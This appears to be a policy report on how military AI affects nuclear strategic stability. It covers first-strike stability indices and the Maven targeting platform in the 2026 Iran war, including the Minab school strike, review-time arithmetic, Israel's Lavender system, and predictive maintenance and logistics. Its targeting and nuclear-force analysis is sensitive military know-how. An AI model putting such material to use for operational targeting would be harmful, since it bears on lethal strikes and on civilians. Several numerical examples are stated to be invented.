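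Artillery-spotting software could save or end many lives, but it would not usually change strategic stability. It could do so by shifting the conventional balance, if it helped North break through South's front within weeks. Launcher-spotting software could change strategic stability without such a breakthrough, even if it worked badly.

Some military targets have both conventional and nuclear roles. A unit searching for an Iskander launcher to protect its own troops from conventional missiles is also searching for a weapon that can carry nuclear warheads, and an image of the launcher won't necessarily show which kind is loaded. The launcher's owner may therefore see the search as a threat to its nuclear forces, even if the searching side considers the launcher an ordinary battlefield target. Neither side could settle the question by examining the AI system's code.

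### The effect may be stabilising

Software that makes retaliatory forces harder to find or destroy generally helps stability. If South uses AI to choose better hiding places for its launchers, North loses some of its ability to strike first, but South has less reason to fear a surprise attack and fire early. Kent takes this point from Schelling, who argued that a country could benefit from having an enemy that is invulnerable to a first strike.

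Better information can also help. The Loop's *Using emerging technology for escalation management* gives the example of satellite imagery, which outsiders can use to check the nuclear threats Russia has made since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. If a government announced that it was moving nuclear weapons but images showed no unusual activity at its storage sites, other governments would have a reason to stay calm. The same images could also help an attacker, as with Schelling's reconnaissance satellites.

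A military use of AI can affect stability in the opposite way from what people expect. Kent calculated that sending more submarines to sea and mobile missiles out of garrison early in a crisis improved stability, because it left fewer weapons exposed to a first strike. Software that helped forces disperse quickly could therefore be stabilising. But Kent's calculation did not include the risk that the other side might mistake the dispersal for preparation to attack. It is better, as Kent also thought, to have forces that are already hard to destroy on an ordinary day.

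### Putting a number on first-strike stability

Kent and Thaler developed an index to compare nuclear forces in RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989). Older calculations of deterrence compared the damage the Soviet Union would suffer if it attacked with the damage it would suffer if nothing happened, which was zero. Kent thought leaders in a deep crisis would instead compare striking first with waiting and risking being struck first.

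The index begins with the cost of a nuclear war to each side:

cost to A = D_A + λ(1 − D_B)

D_A is the share of A's people, industry and other valued assets that the war destroys, and D_B is the same for B. The second term represents the damage that A fails to inflict. Kent assumed that each side cares more about its own survival than about damaging the other, so he set λ at 0.3. If both sides lose 70 per cent, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.79.

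Let C₁ be a side's cost if it strikes first and C₂ its cost if it strikes second. Then

index = (C₁/C₂ for North) × (C₁/C₂ for South).

An index of 1 means that neither side does better by going first, and 0 means that at least one side could go first without losing anything.

The earlier example can show how detection affects the index. South has 400 single-warhead missiles, 200 of them hidden. North fires three shots at every missile it can locate, each with an even chance of success. North has thousands of warheads out of South's reach and can destroy 95 per cent of South's valued assets whoever strikes first. If South strikes first, it fires all 400 missiles at North's cities and industry and destroys 85 per cent of them. With 225 warheads it would destroy 70 per cent, with 181 it would destroy 62 per cent, and with 94 it would destroy 40 per cent. All these figures are invented.

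| | Before the advance | North finds 150 hidden missiles | South hides 100 of them again |
|---|---|---|---|
| South's surviving missiles if North strikes first | 225 | 94 | 181 |
| North's C₁/C₂ | 0.715/0.865 = 0.827 | 0.415/0.865 = 0.480 | 0.635/0.865 = 0.734 |
| South's C₁/C₂ | 0.995/1.040 = 0.957 | 0.995/1.130 = 0.881 | 0.995/1.064 = 0.935 |
| **Index** | **0.79** | **0.42** | **0.69** |

Better detection cuts the index nearly in half. Striking first is now less than half as bad for North as striking second. South's position worsens too, because it can do much less damage if it waits. The index falls even though South has 400 missiles in every column, which fits the finding in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) that the types of forces and how a state deploys them affect stability more than their number. Hiding 100 missiles again reverses most of the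 fall, which shows why countermeasures matter.

The result depends little on the choice of λ. With λ at 0, the index falls from 0.82 to 0.47 after the advance, and with λ at 1, it falls from 0.73 to 0.35. *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* (Canavan, 1997), written at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, uses a related ratio and also finds little sensitivity to this preference. In Canavan's model, stability falls as each weapon becomes more likely to destroy its target. A different measure can give a different answer, however. Some Russian analyses use only the cost of striking second. For North, that cost is 0.865 in every column of the example, so the measure shows no change even though North's temptation to strike first has grown a great deal. Canavan considers the measure logically inconsistent in some important cases.

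Kent normally used the index to compare sets of forces and did not treat any single value as a true measure of the world's stability. That is the right way to use it for AI. The index covers only what nuclear forces could do to each other, so false alarms, stress and the conventional balance need separate judgement. It also includes only two countries. In a March 2026 interview for Horns of a Dilemma, a security podcast, Harold Trinkunas explains that assumptions based on the American–Soviet relationship no longer hold when there are more nuclear-armed states and wider access to AI. If South builds more launchers because it fears North, a third country may feel threatened by them.

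### A rival criterion: strategic assets

Ding and Dafoe use "strategic" to mean something else. They want to identify the goods and technologies that need attention from the highest levels of government, and propose the formula

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization.

Importance is economic or military usefulness. An externality is a benefit or harm that companies and individual military services don't fully take into account when they act alone. Nationalization is how much these effects help one country relative to its rivals, instead of spreading to everyone. The formula multiplies importance, externality and nationalization, so an asset that scores close to zero on any of them is not very strategic.

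"The Logic of Strategic Assets" describes three ways an asset can be strategic. It may have high barriers to entry, as aircraft engines do, so that an early leader is hard to catch. It may benefit the whole economy or armed forces, as railways did in the nineteenth century. Or a country may depend on a supply that an enemy can cut off, as Germany depended on Chilean nitrates for explosives before the British blockade in the First World War.

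This criterion can give very different results from the six tests. Nuclear weapons may score low on externality because governments already give them full attention. Rayon fibre could score high. In 1988 the only producer of a type critical to American missiles and rockets announced that it was closing, and officials had to negotiate a deal to keep it open. But the closure would not have given anyone a sudden reason to strike first. Ding and Dafoe think that AI is strategic mainly because it can spread benefits through the whole economy and armed forces. By that standard, ordinary software that improves administration everywhere could deserve more high-level attention than a tracking program that a military service already funds properly.

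Their criterion is better for deciding what a government should support or protect from dependence on foreign suppliers, while the six tests are better for deciding what could make a nuclear-armed rival feel threatened. An analyst needs both to assess the long-term balance of power.

Ding and Dafoe also give an example of why judging single uses is safer than judging broad categories. In the 1980s, American officials worried about a trade deficit in high-tech industries, but their figures included scales and cash registers. When analysts counted high-tech products instead of whole industries, a deficit of $17 billion for 1985 to 1988 became a surplus of $3.5 billion.

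### A broader view from China

The Chinese scholar Cai Cuihong uses a broader definition of strategic stability, under which many more uses of AI would count as strategic. In *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*, written in about 2019, Cai argues that the nuclear stability of the Cold War has developed into "complex strategic stability", which also covers conventional forces, cyberspace, economic ties and political relations among many countries. The Chinese and Russian governments took a similar position in a joint statement in June 2016, which objected to treating strategic stability as a purely military matter of nuclear weapons.

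Cai argues that AI can affect this wider stability by changing nuclear forces, strengthening conventional forces, spreading through everything that makes a country powerful, encouraging behaviour that escalates conflicts, and causing anxiety. Nearly all the nuclear applications Cai lists could have good or bad effects. Cai's view on the survival of nuclear forces is close to the Western one. Better target recognition and sensor integration could weaken confidence in retaliation, especially in China and Russia, which rely mainly on mobile missiles, although Cai also calls such systems extremely difficult to develop.

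The larger disagreement is over whether strategic stability includes the balance of power in peacetime. AI might produce a winner-takes-all economy, which would upset the balance among major powers, or it might help poorer countries catch up. Britain was decades or even centuries ahead of China in technology when they went to war in 1839, but Cai thinks developing countries can now match some advances within a year or two. Cai considers this good for stability because it supports a world with several centres of power. An American strategist who worries mainly about surprise attack might not consider it a matter of strategic stability at all.

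Such a broad definition makes it hard to rank military uses, since almost anything that affects national strength can qualify, but it still helps predict reactions. Cai observes that many Chinese experts instinctively see American actions that may harm China as containment, and that many Americans attribute hidden ambitions to China's military modernisation. To predict what would alarm Beijing, an analyst should therefore use a Chinese understanding of the threat, even when ranking the use by a narrower standard. However, Cai's essay is one scholar's account and doesn't show what Chinese leaders would do in a crisis.

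### Does technology drive escalation at all?

Caitlin Talmadge doubts that new technology usually causes wars to escalate. *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019) examines three Cold War cases and finds little evidence that technology was an independent, primary cause of escalation that governments could otherwise have avoided. Technology was more likely an intermediate step between other causes and escalation. If political aims are the main cause, a list of dangerous technologies could distract from the disputes that make them dangerous.

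*The People Behind the Guns*, published by South Asian Voices, applies the argument to India and Pakistan after India revoked the special status of Jammu and Kashmir in 2019. Drawing on the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, it emphasizes what the governments intend and what losses they will accept. But governments also need the means to escalate, so technology matters even in this account.

Schelling's condition for waiting, p < 1 − h, helps separate the effects of technology and politics. Here h is the value of a successful surprise attack compared with peace, which better detection can raise. The chance that the other side will attack whatever the first side does is p, which depends much more on politics. If h rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the value of p above which striking first is better falls from 50 per cent to 30. This makes no difference between Britain and France, where p is close to zero,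 but in a crisis where p is already 40 per cent, it makes striking first the better choice.

Talmadge's cases are good evidence against assuming that a new weapon will cause escalation by itself, but weaker evidence about how much AI could add to a crisis that has already begun. There are only three cases, and the Cold War never produced a nuclear exchange whose causes anyone could study. The objection also applies less well to inadvertent escalation. In the war over the strait, North and South are fighting for political aims, but North's limited attack looks like preparation for a nuclear one because of the shared satellite.

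Talmadge's argument is a good reason to judge a use for a specific pair of governments and the dispute between them. For example, American software that finds missile launchers should worry Beijing far more than London.

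## Intelligence analysis and target selection

American forces already use AI to find targets and plan attacks, and used it heavily in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Their main system is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It covers most of the steps from sensor data to strike, but a person formally approves each attack, so it is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. This use is clearly near-term, and whether it could change strategic stability depends mostly on what the targets are.

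### How the Maven Smart System works

Maven is a Pentagon programme with several products, including image-recognition models. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the Maven Smart System is the platform that shows their output on one screen.

The platform first puts drone video, satellite radar images, intercepted signals and written reports on one map. These often come in incompatible formats, and staff used to consult separate systems or even printouts from different terminals. In 2024 the platform drew on 179 data sources at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, says people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

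Image-recognition software then searches the pictures and draws a yellow box around anything that resembles a radar. An analyst confirms or corrects the label. Analysts who searched the pictures themselves had fallen far behind. An executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

The staff must then rank the candidates. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can ask the system for a list of one type of target, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, ranked by strategic importance. Language models help because they can process thousands of detections and search for patterns over time. For instance, if a box appears on the same hill every night and is gone by morning, a model might identify a possible mobile radar there.

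Accounts differ on how much the language model contributes. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude, the Anthropic model in the platform when the war began, does not directly create targets but works with other software to identify points of interest. The distinction is small, because a point of interest near the top of a ranked list is likely to become a target. The ranking also requires judgement, in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, because somebody has to decide what "important" means.

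Once the commander picks a radar, a recommendation algorithm compares the available aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and proposes the best ones. An officer reviews the proposal and authorises the strike or forwards it for further approval, according to Vision of Humanity. The user can send the order from the same screen and watch the result through a drone's camera.

Some targets enter the system from sources other than image recognition. A fixed building may come from a database that intelligence analysts compiled years earlier, and image recognition may play no part in choosing it.

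### From drone video to 100,000 users

Project Maven started in 2017 with Google as an early partner. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that the software was in use on real missions by October 2019. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven's image recognition correctly detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, but it couldn't show who was inside. The ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

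Maven gradually took over later steps in the targeting chain. In 2020 it sent fire orders to a rocket launcher in a test, and by 2023 it was generating fire missions in real operations from Qatar, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. In November 2024, Palantir and Anthropic announced that they would bring Claude to classified networks.

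The number of Maven Smart System users rose from about 20,000 in May 2025 to 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) attributes the latest figure to a Pentagon official. Palantir says the number doubles every six months. At that rate, 20,000 users would have become about 50,000 by January and 127,000 by September, so the official figures roughly fit the company's claim. But having an account doesn't mean using the system regularly, and accounts are becoming easier to get. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 1 October the Marine Corps made accounts available to authorised personnel at every level of the commands it covers.

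There is better evidence that the armed forces depend on the platform. Every regional combatant command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered that it become a programme of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. The Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion in 2027 funding for it and a companion system. It has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), so going back would be difficult.

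The software inside the platform changes quickly. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic in early 2026 because the company would not drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that by September all the Maven work had moved to other models, and users had ChatGPT and Grok instead. Any performance measurements from the war's first week were therefore taken on a different system from the one in service now.

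In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the agents do not select or strike targets autonomously. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* reports doubts about both the agents and their supervision. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argued in 2025 that language models do a limited amount of computation for each word they produce, so they will make things up when a task needs more. Agents can partly avoid this by working in many steps and using ordinary software. Supervision may be harder to solve. A defence intelligence official outside the project told Defense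 One that many Pentagon offices are deploying agents and that tracking each one's performance is a major challenge.

### What the war on Iran shows

In the first 24 hours of the war, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS describes this as ten times what was possible before the platform existed. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, later gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

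These totals are evidence of pace, but they measure a whole military campaign. The supply of aircraft and missiles also limits the number of strikes, and planners can prepare for the first day of a war long before it starts. AI therefore probably explains only part of the tenfold increase.

The best evidence on staffing comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The evidence on speed is weaker. An unnamed official credits image recognition with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase, but doesn't explain how either was measured.

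None of this shows that the targets were the right ones. CSIS writes that the platform can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, but gives no accuracy figures. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Recognition models have improved since then, so these figures are a poor guide to the system of late 2026, but the software was already in combat use when it was less accurate than the people it assisted.

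Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm to civilians or made targeting more accurate. The rise in civilian deaths mentioned in the article's title may not be due to AI, since heavier fighting or looser rules could have the same effect. Comparing similar strikes with and without the software, including how often each hit the wrong target, would help isolate the software's effect.

The evidence that faster targeting leads to victory is poor. By July the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was still effectively blockaded, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders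 had confused speed and scale with military victory. Commanders can use Maven to decide which radar to hit next and with what, but not to find out whether hitting it will make the Iranian government give in.

### The Minab school

On the first morning of the war, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. In April the local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils. Early reports gave higher totals, and many described a girls' school, although 73 of the pupils the prosecutor counted were boys.

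Iran accused the United States and Israel of striking the school, according to AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026). Iran's Foreign Ministry maintains that the school could not have been a lawful target under any circumstances. Israel denied any role, according to The Washington Post (2026). President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain, and then said he would accept the result of the Pentagon's investigation, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

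That investigation's preliminary finding was that the United States had carried out the strike, two American officials said in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). By June, the US government had publicly acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base. Central Command received the findings of an independent investigation in April, according to KEYT. KEYT's official source attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and needed more examination. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

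The evidence of American responsibility is strong, though the US has not formally admitted it. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes an analysis of satellite images, photographs and video that found at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile had struck the cluster of buildings. Trump suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks too, but no US official has offered evidence for this.

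There is also good evidence that outdated intelligence was a cause. The school building once belonged to the neighbouring base but was fenced off some time between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, according to Defense One (2026), citing The New York Times. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But a reviewer who didn't compare them with older images would have had little reason to doubt the file.

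The number of people who had a chance to stop the strike is less certain. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings in the Pentagon's own target-development platform to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school. Both accounts could be true, but the findings that would confirm or correct them are still secret.

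The role of AI is not established. The New York Times reported that investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame. Semafor's sources blame people, while O'Connor cites media reports in which officials also mention over-reliance on AI. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the company's software had helped select targets in Iran.

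These accounts are partly compatible. The software may have played no part in putting the school on the list, but the pace it made possible may still have discouraged people from checking. Defense One argues that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate the steps. But the wrong entry was years old, and a slow headquarters working from the same file could have made the same mistake. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing when the site went on the strike list, who received the warnings and how long they had to act on them.

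Software could also have helped prevent the strike. The Decoder notes that an automatic comparison with a public map service might have flagged the school for a person to examine. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. A 2022 Pentagon strategy called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, but the Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026).

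### How many minutes does each target get?

Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate, as Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports. Simple arithmetic shows when that would happen:

minutes per target = reviewers × minutes each works per day ÷ (targets per day × reviewers needed for each target).

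In the table, each reviewer spends an entire 12-hour shift, or 720 minutes, on review. The American staffing figures for the Iran war are not public, so the table uses three invented teams. The middle one is the size of the cell in the 2023–24 exercises.

| Reviewers | 340 targets a day | 1,000 targets a day | 1,000 a day, two reviewers for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
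| 20 | 42 minutes | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 | 3.5 hours | 72 minutes | 36 minutes |

Fourteen minutes is enough to compare a recent picture with an older one and search a public map, but not to find out from another agency what a building is for or to send a drone for a fresh look. With five reviewers, there is hardly time to read the file.

The time available per target shrinks higher up the chain of command. If a single commander has to approve all 1,000 targets in 24 hours, each gets 86 seconds, even if the commander works without a break. Delegating approval allows more time for each target, but lower-ranking people then make the decisions.

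Planning ahead makes a much bigger difference. If the same 20 reviewers examine 1,000 targets during the 30 days before a war, they have more than seven hours for each. The number of strikes on the first day is therefore a poor guide to how rushed the review was. The daily arithmetic matters most later, when the prepared list runs out and staff have to approve targets as the software finds them. The Minab school was a first-day target. If it was on a list from before the war, a failure to use the available time is a more likely explanation than a lack of time.

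Besides time, a real review requires a reviewer who has information from outside the file and the software, and who is free to reject the target without having to justify the delay. Automation bias makes independent information especially important. An armed force could show that its review is real by publishing how often reviewers reject proposals and how often later checks find that they approved a bad one. If reviewers reject almost nothing, the proposals may be excellent or the review may be a formality, and the later checks would show which.

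Striking faster also increases the total number of mistakes unless accuracy improves too. If 1 per cent of approved targets are wrong, 100 strikes a day produce one mistake and 1,000 produce ten. Over 13,000 strikes, that would be 130 mistakes. A force that strikes ten times as fast has to cut its error rate to a tenth to keep the daily number of mistakes the same.

### Israel's systems in Gaza

The best-known report of a very short review is *"Lavender"*, which the journalist Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender, which rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 of them. The officers put its error rate at about 10 per cent and said that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each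 person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said that analysts have to examine each target independently.

If the officers' figures are right, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, and about 3,700 of the names would have been wrong. No public record settles the disagreement between the officers and the army. Either way, these labels are harder to check than a radar station's, because an analyst can see a radar in a picture but can't see whether someone belongs to an armed group. To correct such a label, a reviewer needs separate intelligence about the person, which takes much longer than 20 seconds to find and read.

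### Labelled images for anyone

The detection step is no longer limited to armed forces with their own satellites. In 2026 the Chinese company MizarVision published satellite images of American military deployments on which AI had labelled the equipment. This fits Ding and Dafoe's expectation that nobody will keep a large lead in such software.

Targeting requires more than a labelled picture. The picture may be hours or days old by the time anyone sees it, which matters little for a runway but a great deal for a vehicle that can move. The buyer also needs a way to check the label and weapons that can reach the target. Recognising large aircraft on an open airfield is about the easiest version of the task, so the images are weak evidence of how well the same software would find something under a camouflage net.

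Like Schelling's reconnaissance satellites, such images can strengthen or weaken stability. They expose the build-up for a large surprise attack, but they can also help a government, or an armed group with a few long-range drones, choose which part of an air base to hit.

### How soon, and how much does it matter?

A single grade for "Maven" would hide real differences between its jobs, so the table grades each separately as of December 2026.

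| Job | Stage | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Combining data and managing strikes on one map | Routine use at scale | Use in every combatant command, replacement of older systems, regular budget |
| Detecting objects in images for an analyst to confirm | Operational use, probably routine | Combat use since at least 2019 |
| Using language models to summarise, search and rank | Operational use | Reported use in the Iran war, change of models in 2026 |
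| Using agents that scan for targets and propose options continuously | Funded programme, possibly operational | June 2026 announcement |

The strategic grade depends on whom the system is used against. If the targets are unconnected to nuclear forces and no nuclear-armed government risks losing a war, a faster campaign would probably not change strategic stability. The war on Iran is close to this case, since Iran had no nuclear weapons. The war has killed many people and done great damage, but it has given no government a reason to fear for its own nuclear forces, except through the example it set.

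The speed of a limited attack on a nuclear power can change how that country's leaders interpret it. Suppose South has 2,000 sites that North would want to hit in a conventional war, and 60 of them, such as radars and command posts, also serve South's nuclear forces, an overlap known as entanglement. North doesn't know which sites are shared, so it hits them at the same rate as the others. At 100 targets a day, North destroys about three shared sites daily, and South's leaders have a week or more to notice the pattern, complain and find out whether North is hitting those sites on purpose. At 1,000 targets a day, South loses about 30 shared sites, half of them, on the first day. North's plan is the same in both cases, but the faster attack looks much more like the start of an attempt to disarm South.

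Attacks on leaders are another reason for alarm. The strikes of the first 24 hours killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. A nuclear-armed government that fears a similar attack might authorise more officers to launch, or keep its forces on higher alert, so that it could still retaliate if its leaders were killed. Either precaution makes an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

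The Iranian case also gives some reason for calm. If 13,000 strikes did not defeat Iran in nine months, AI targeting alone is unlikely to make a large nuclear power's army collapse in a few days. Such a collapse would be the most direct way for a conventional campaign to provoke nuclear threats. The attacker would run short of weapons and the means to resupply them well before the software ran out of targets to suggest. According to Harper, Stanley himself says the Pentagon has underestimated how long wars last and is not good at integrating its supply chains.

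But rivals may respond to what they think the system can do. American officials have publicly described AI as a way to act faster than an enemy can react. Two of the three regional commands partnered in Agent Network cover the Pacific and Europe, where the likely opponents are China and Russia. Chinese and Russian planners would be prudent to assume that the system's target list will one day include their mobile launchers, which would be a far more consequential use.

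North could reduce the danger by setting its software never to propose a site that serves South's nuclear forces. This would be worth doing, but the exclusion list would miss any site that intelligence had failed to identify as nuclear. At Minab, a wall and a new entrance were visible from space for about a decade, yet the file still described the building as military. If South moved a nuclear command post into an ordinary communications bunker, there might be no visible change.

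## Logistics, maintenance and staff work

Armed forces use AI to predict which parts will fail, to plan transport and stocks, and to draft or sort documents. These uses are near-term because civilian firms do much the same work and people can usually catch the mistakes. They seldom threaten a rival's ability to retaliate or give anyone a reason to strike first. It is less clear whether better supply could decide a long war and so shift the balance of power.

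### Predicting which parts will fail

A mechanic can replace a part after it breaks, on a fixed schedule, or when there is evidence that it is about to fail. *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, uses a tyre as an example. Waiting for a blowout may also wreck the suspension. Changing tyres every 30,000 miles or three years prevents most blowouts but wastes good tyres. Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings and the history of similar tyres to better time the replacement.

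The method needs readings from machines before they failed, and repair records that show what failed and when. A model learns which patterns came before a failure, such as a change in a gearbox's vibration, and estimates the chance that a part will fail before the next inspection. Somebody still has to decide how high a chance justifies a repair. Suppose changing a gearbox early costs $50,000 and a failure in flight costs $2 million. Early replacement pays once the chance of failure passes

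50,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 2.5 per cent.

At exactly that threshold, 39 of every 40 gearboxes the mechanics remove would have lasted until the next inspection. The rule is sensible, but the software will seem nearly always wrong to the mechanics.

Mechanics have been sceptical, sometimes with good reason. In the US Navy's first shipboard trial, the crew did not act on the software's prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were incorrect. Sailors acted on more prompts in a second trial, after the Navy had corrected the algorithms and coached the crew. Ships also have limited bandwidth for sending sensor data ashore, and the Navy went from one reading an hour to one a second, or 3,600 times as many.

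If predictive maintenance works, it should reduce unplanned repairs and make machines available more often. The Marine Corps reported that 18 months of it on amphibious assault vehicles cut downtime by 32 per cent and raised availability by 6 per cent. The Navy and Marine Corps estimated that replacing faulty helicopter parts early had avoided 29 emergency landings. Sensors in an Army Apache helicopter detected a fault in a gearbox that might have failed within hours.

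These results come from the services themselves and from limited trials. Army officials told GAO that they had neither a specific measure nor enough historical data to show that predictive maintenance had improved readiness. Vehicles in a trial may also do better simply because they get more attention.

The Pentagon issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002, but by January 2026 the Army, Marine Corps and Air Force still had no finished plan for showing whether the method works. GAO counted 9 of its 16 recommendations as carried out by then. Six of the seven still open are for those three services to set measurable goals or monitor results. The Navy has done both for its own ships and aircraft, and tracks figures such as repair hours per flight hour.

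The choice of measure can hide whether predictive maintenance is working. GAO's *Air Force Readiness* (2026) found that the share of aircraft finishing major maintenance after the original target date rose from 31 per cent in fiscal 2019 to 73 per cent in 2024. But the Air Force mainly reports against revised dates. For 49 per cent of the delayed aircraft from 2020 to 2024, officials changed the target to match the time the work had taken. Some delays occur because mechanics discover defects only after the work begins. Predictive maintenance should find some of those defects earlier, so the original date is a fairer test of its effect than the revised one.

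### From available aircraft to sorties

A sortie is one flight by one aircraft. The number a fleet can fly is roughly

sorties per day = aircraft × share available × sorties per available aircraft per day.

The usual measure of aircraft availability is the mission-capable rate, the share of time an aircraft is safe to fly and able to perform at least one of its missions. For the American F-35 fleet, it fell from 67 per cent in fiscal 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025, according to Janes. Marine Corps Times (2026) reports a target of 80 per cent by 2030. If each available aircraft flew 1.5 sorties a day, 100 F-35s would fly 66 sorties a day at the 2025 rate and 120 at the target rate.

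| Case | Share available | Sorties per day |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 rate | 44% | 66 |
| Same fleet with 32% less downtime | 62% | 93 |
| Fiscal 2021 rate | 67% | about 100 |
| 2030 target | 80% | 120 |

The second row uses the Marines' reported cut in downtime. That cut would give the fleet 41 per cent more sorties, equivalent to buying 41 more aircraft. It would raise availability by only about 6 percentage points in a fleet that was already available 82 per cent of the time, which may explain why the Marines' own gain in availability was small.

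The second row is probably too optimistic for the F-35, because parts shortages cause much of the aircraft's trouble and predicting failures doesn't supply replacement parts. When GAO visited Air Force units for its 2022 report, officials had no spare parts to support predictive maintenance on the KC-135 tanker. Replacing parts early can also make a shortage worse at first.

Having more aircraft available leads to more sorties only if there are enough crews, fuel and weapons. If an air base has fuel for only 80 sorties a day, raising availability above 53 per cent adds none. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) gives the example of a target that needs four missiles of a certain type. Two F-35s could carry them and two pilots are free, but the planning software can't check whether those pilots are qualified to use that missile, because the record is in the squadron's own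 files.

### Planning transport and stocks

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe four steps in keeping artillery supplied. Staff forecast how much ammunition the guns will need, find out what each unit has, place an order, and plan how to deliver it. Units report their stocks and expected needs for up to 72 hours ahead, but these reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Planners then combine them in spreadsheets and slides.

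Software could replace much of that work by updating a draft order as the guns fire. Machine learning can help forecast demand. Choosing the trucks and routes is an optimisation problem, in which a program searches for a plan that meets the deadlines with the vehicles available. FedEx and UPS solve this kind of problem every day, though not under enemy fire. The programs need current data on stocks, vehicles, drivers and roads, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think collecting this data from individual units will be harder than writing the software.

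Useful measures of success are forecast accuracy, late deliveries and shortages. An Army ammunition model made 27,300 forecasts with 74 per cent accuracy, against 25 per cent for the existing system, according to Army command figures in Stars and Stripes (2025). The article doesn't specify how close a forecast had to be to count as accurate. The model was running at sites in the United States, where demand depends a good deal on training schedules, and wartime demand would be much harder to forecast.

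US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo around the world, built its own tools during the war on Iran. It put data scientists beside its operations staff and asked them for a first working version of each tool within 24 hours. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they produced about 33 applications in the first two weeks. All of them ran on the Maven Smart System, which both support staff and targeting cells use. One application picked out and summarised State Department cables on matters such as access to bases and permission to fly over other countries. Another took about 15 seconds to summarise the previous day's movements, including how many were late, which had previously taken hours for a team of four or five people.

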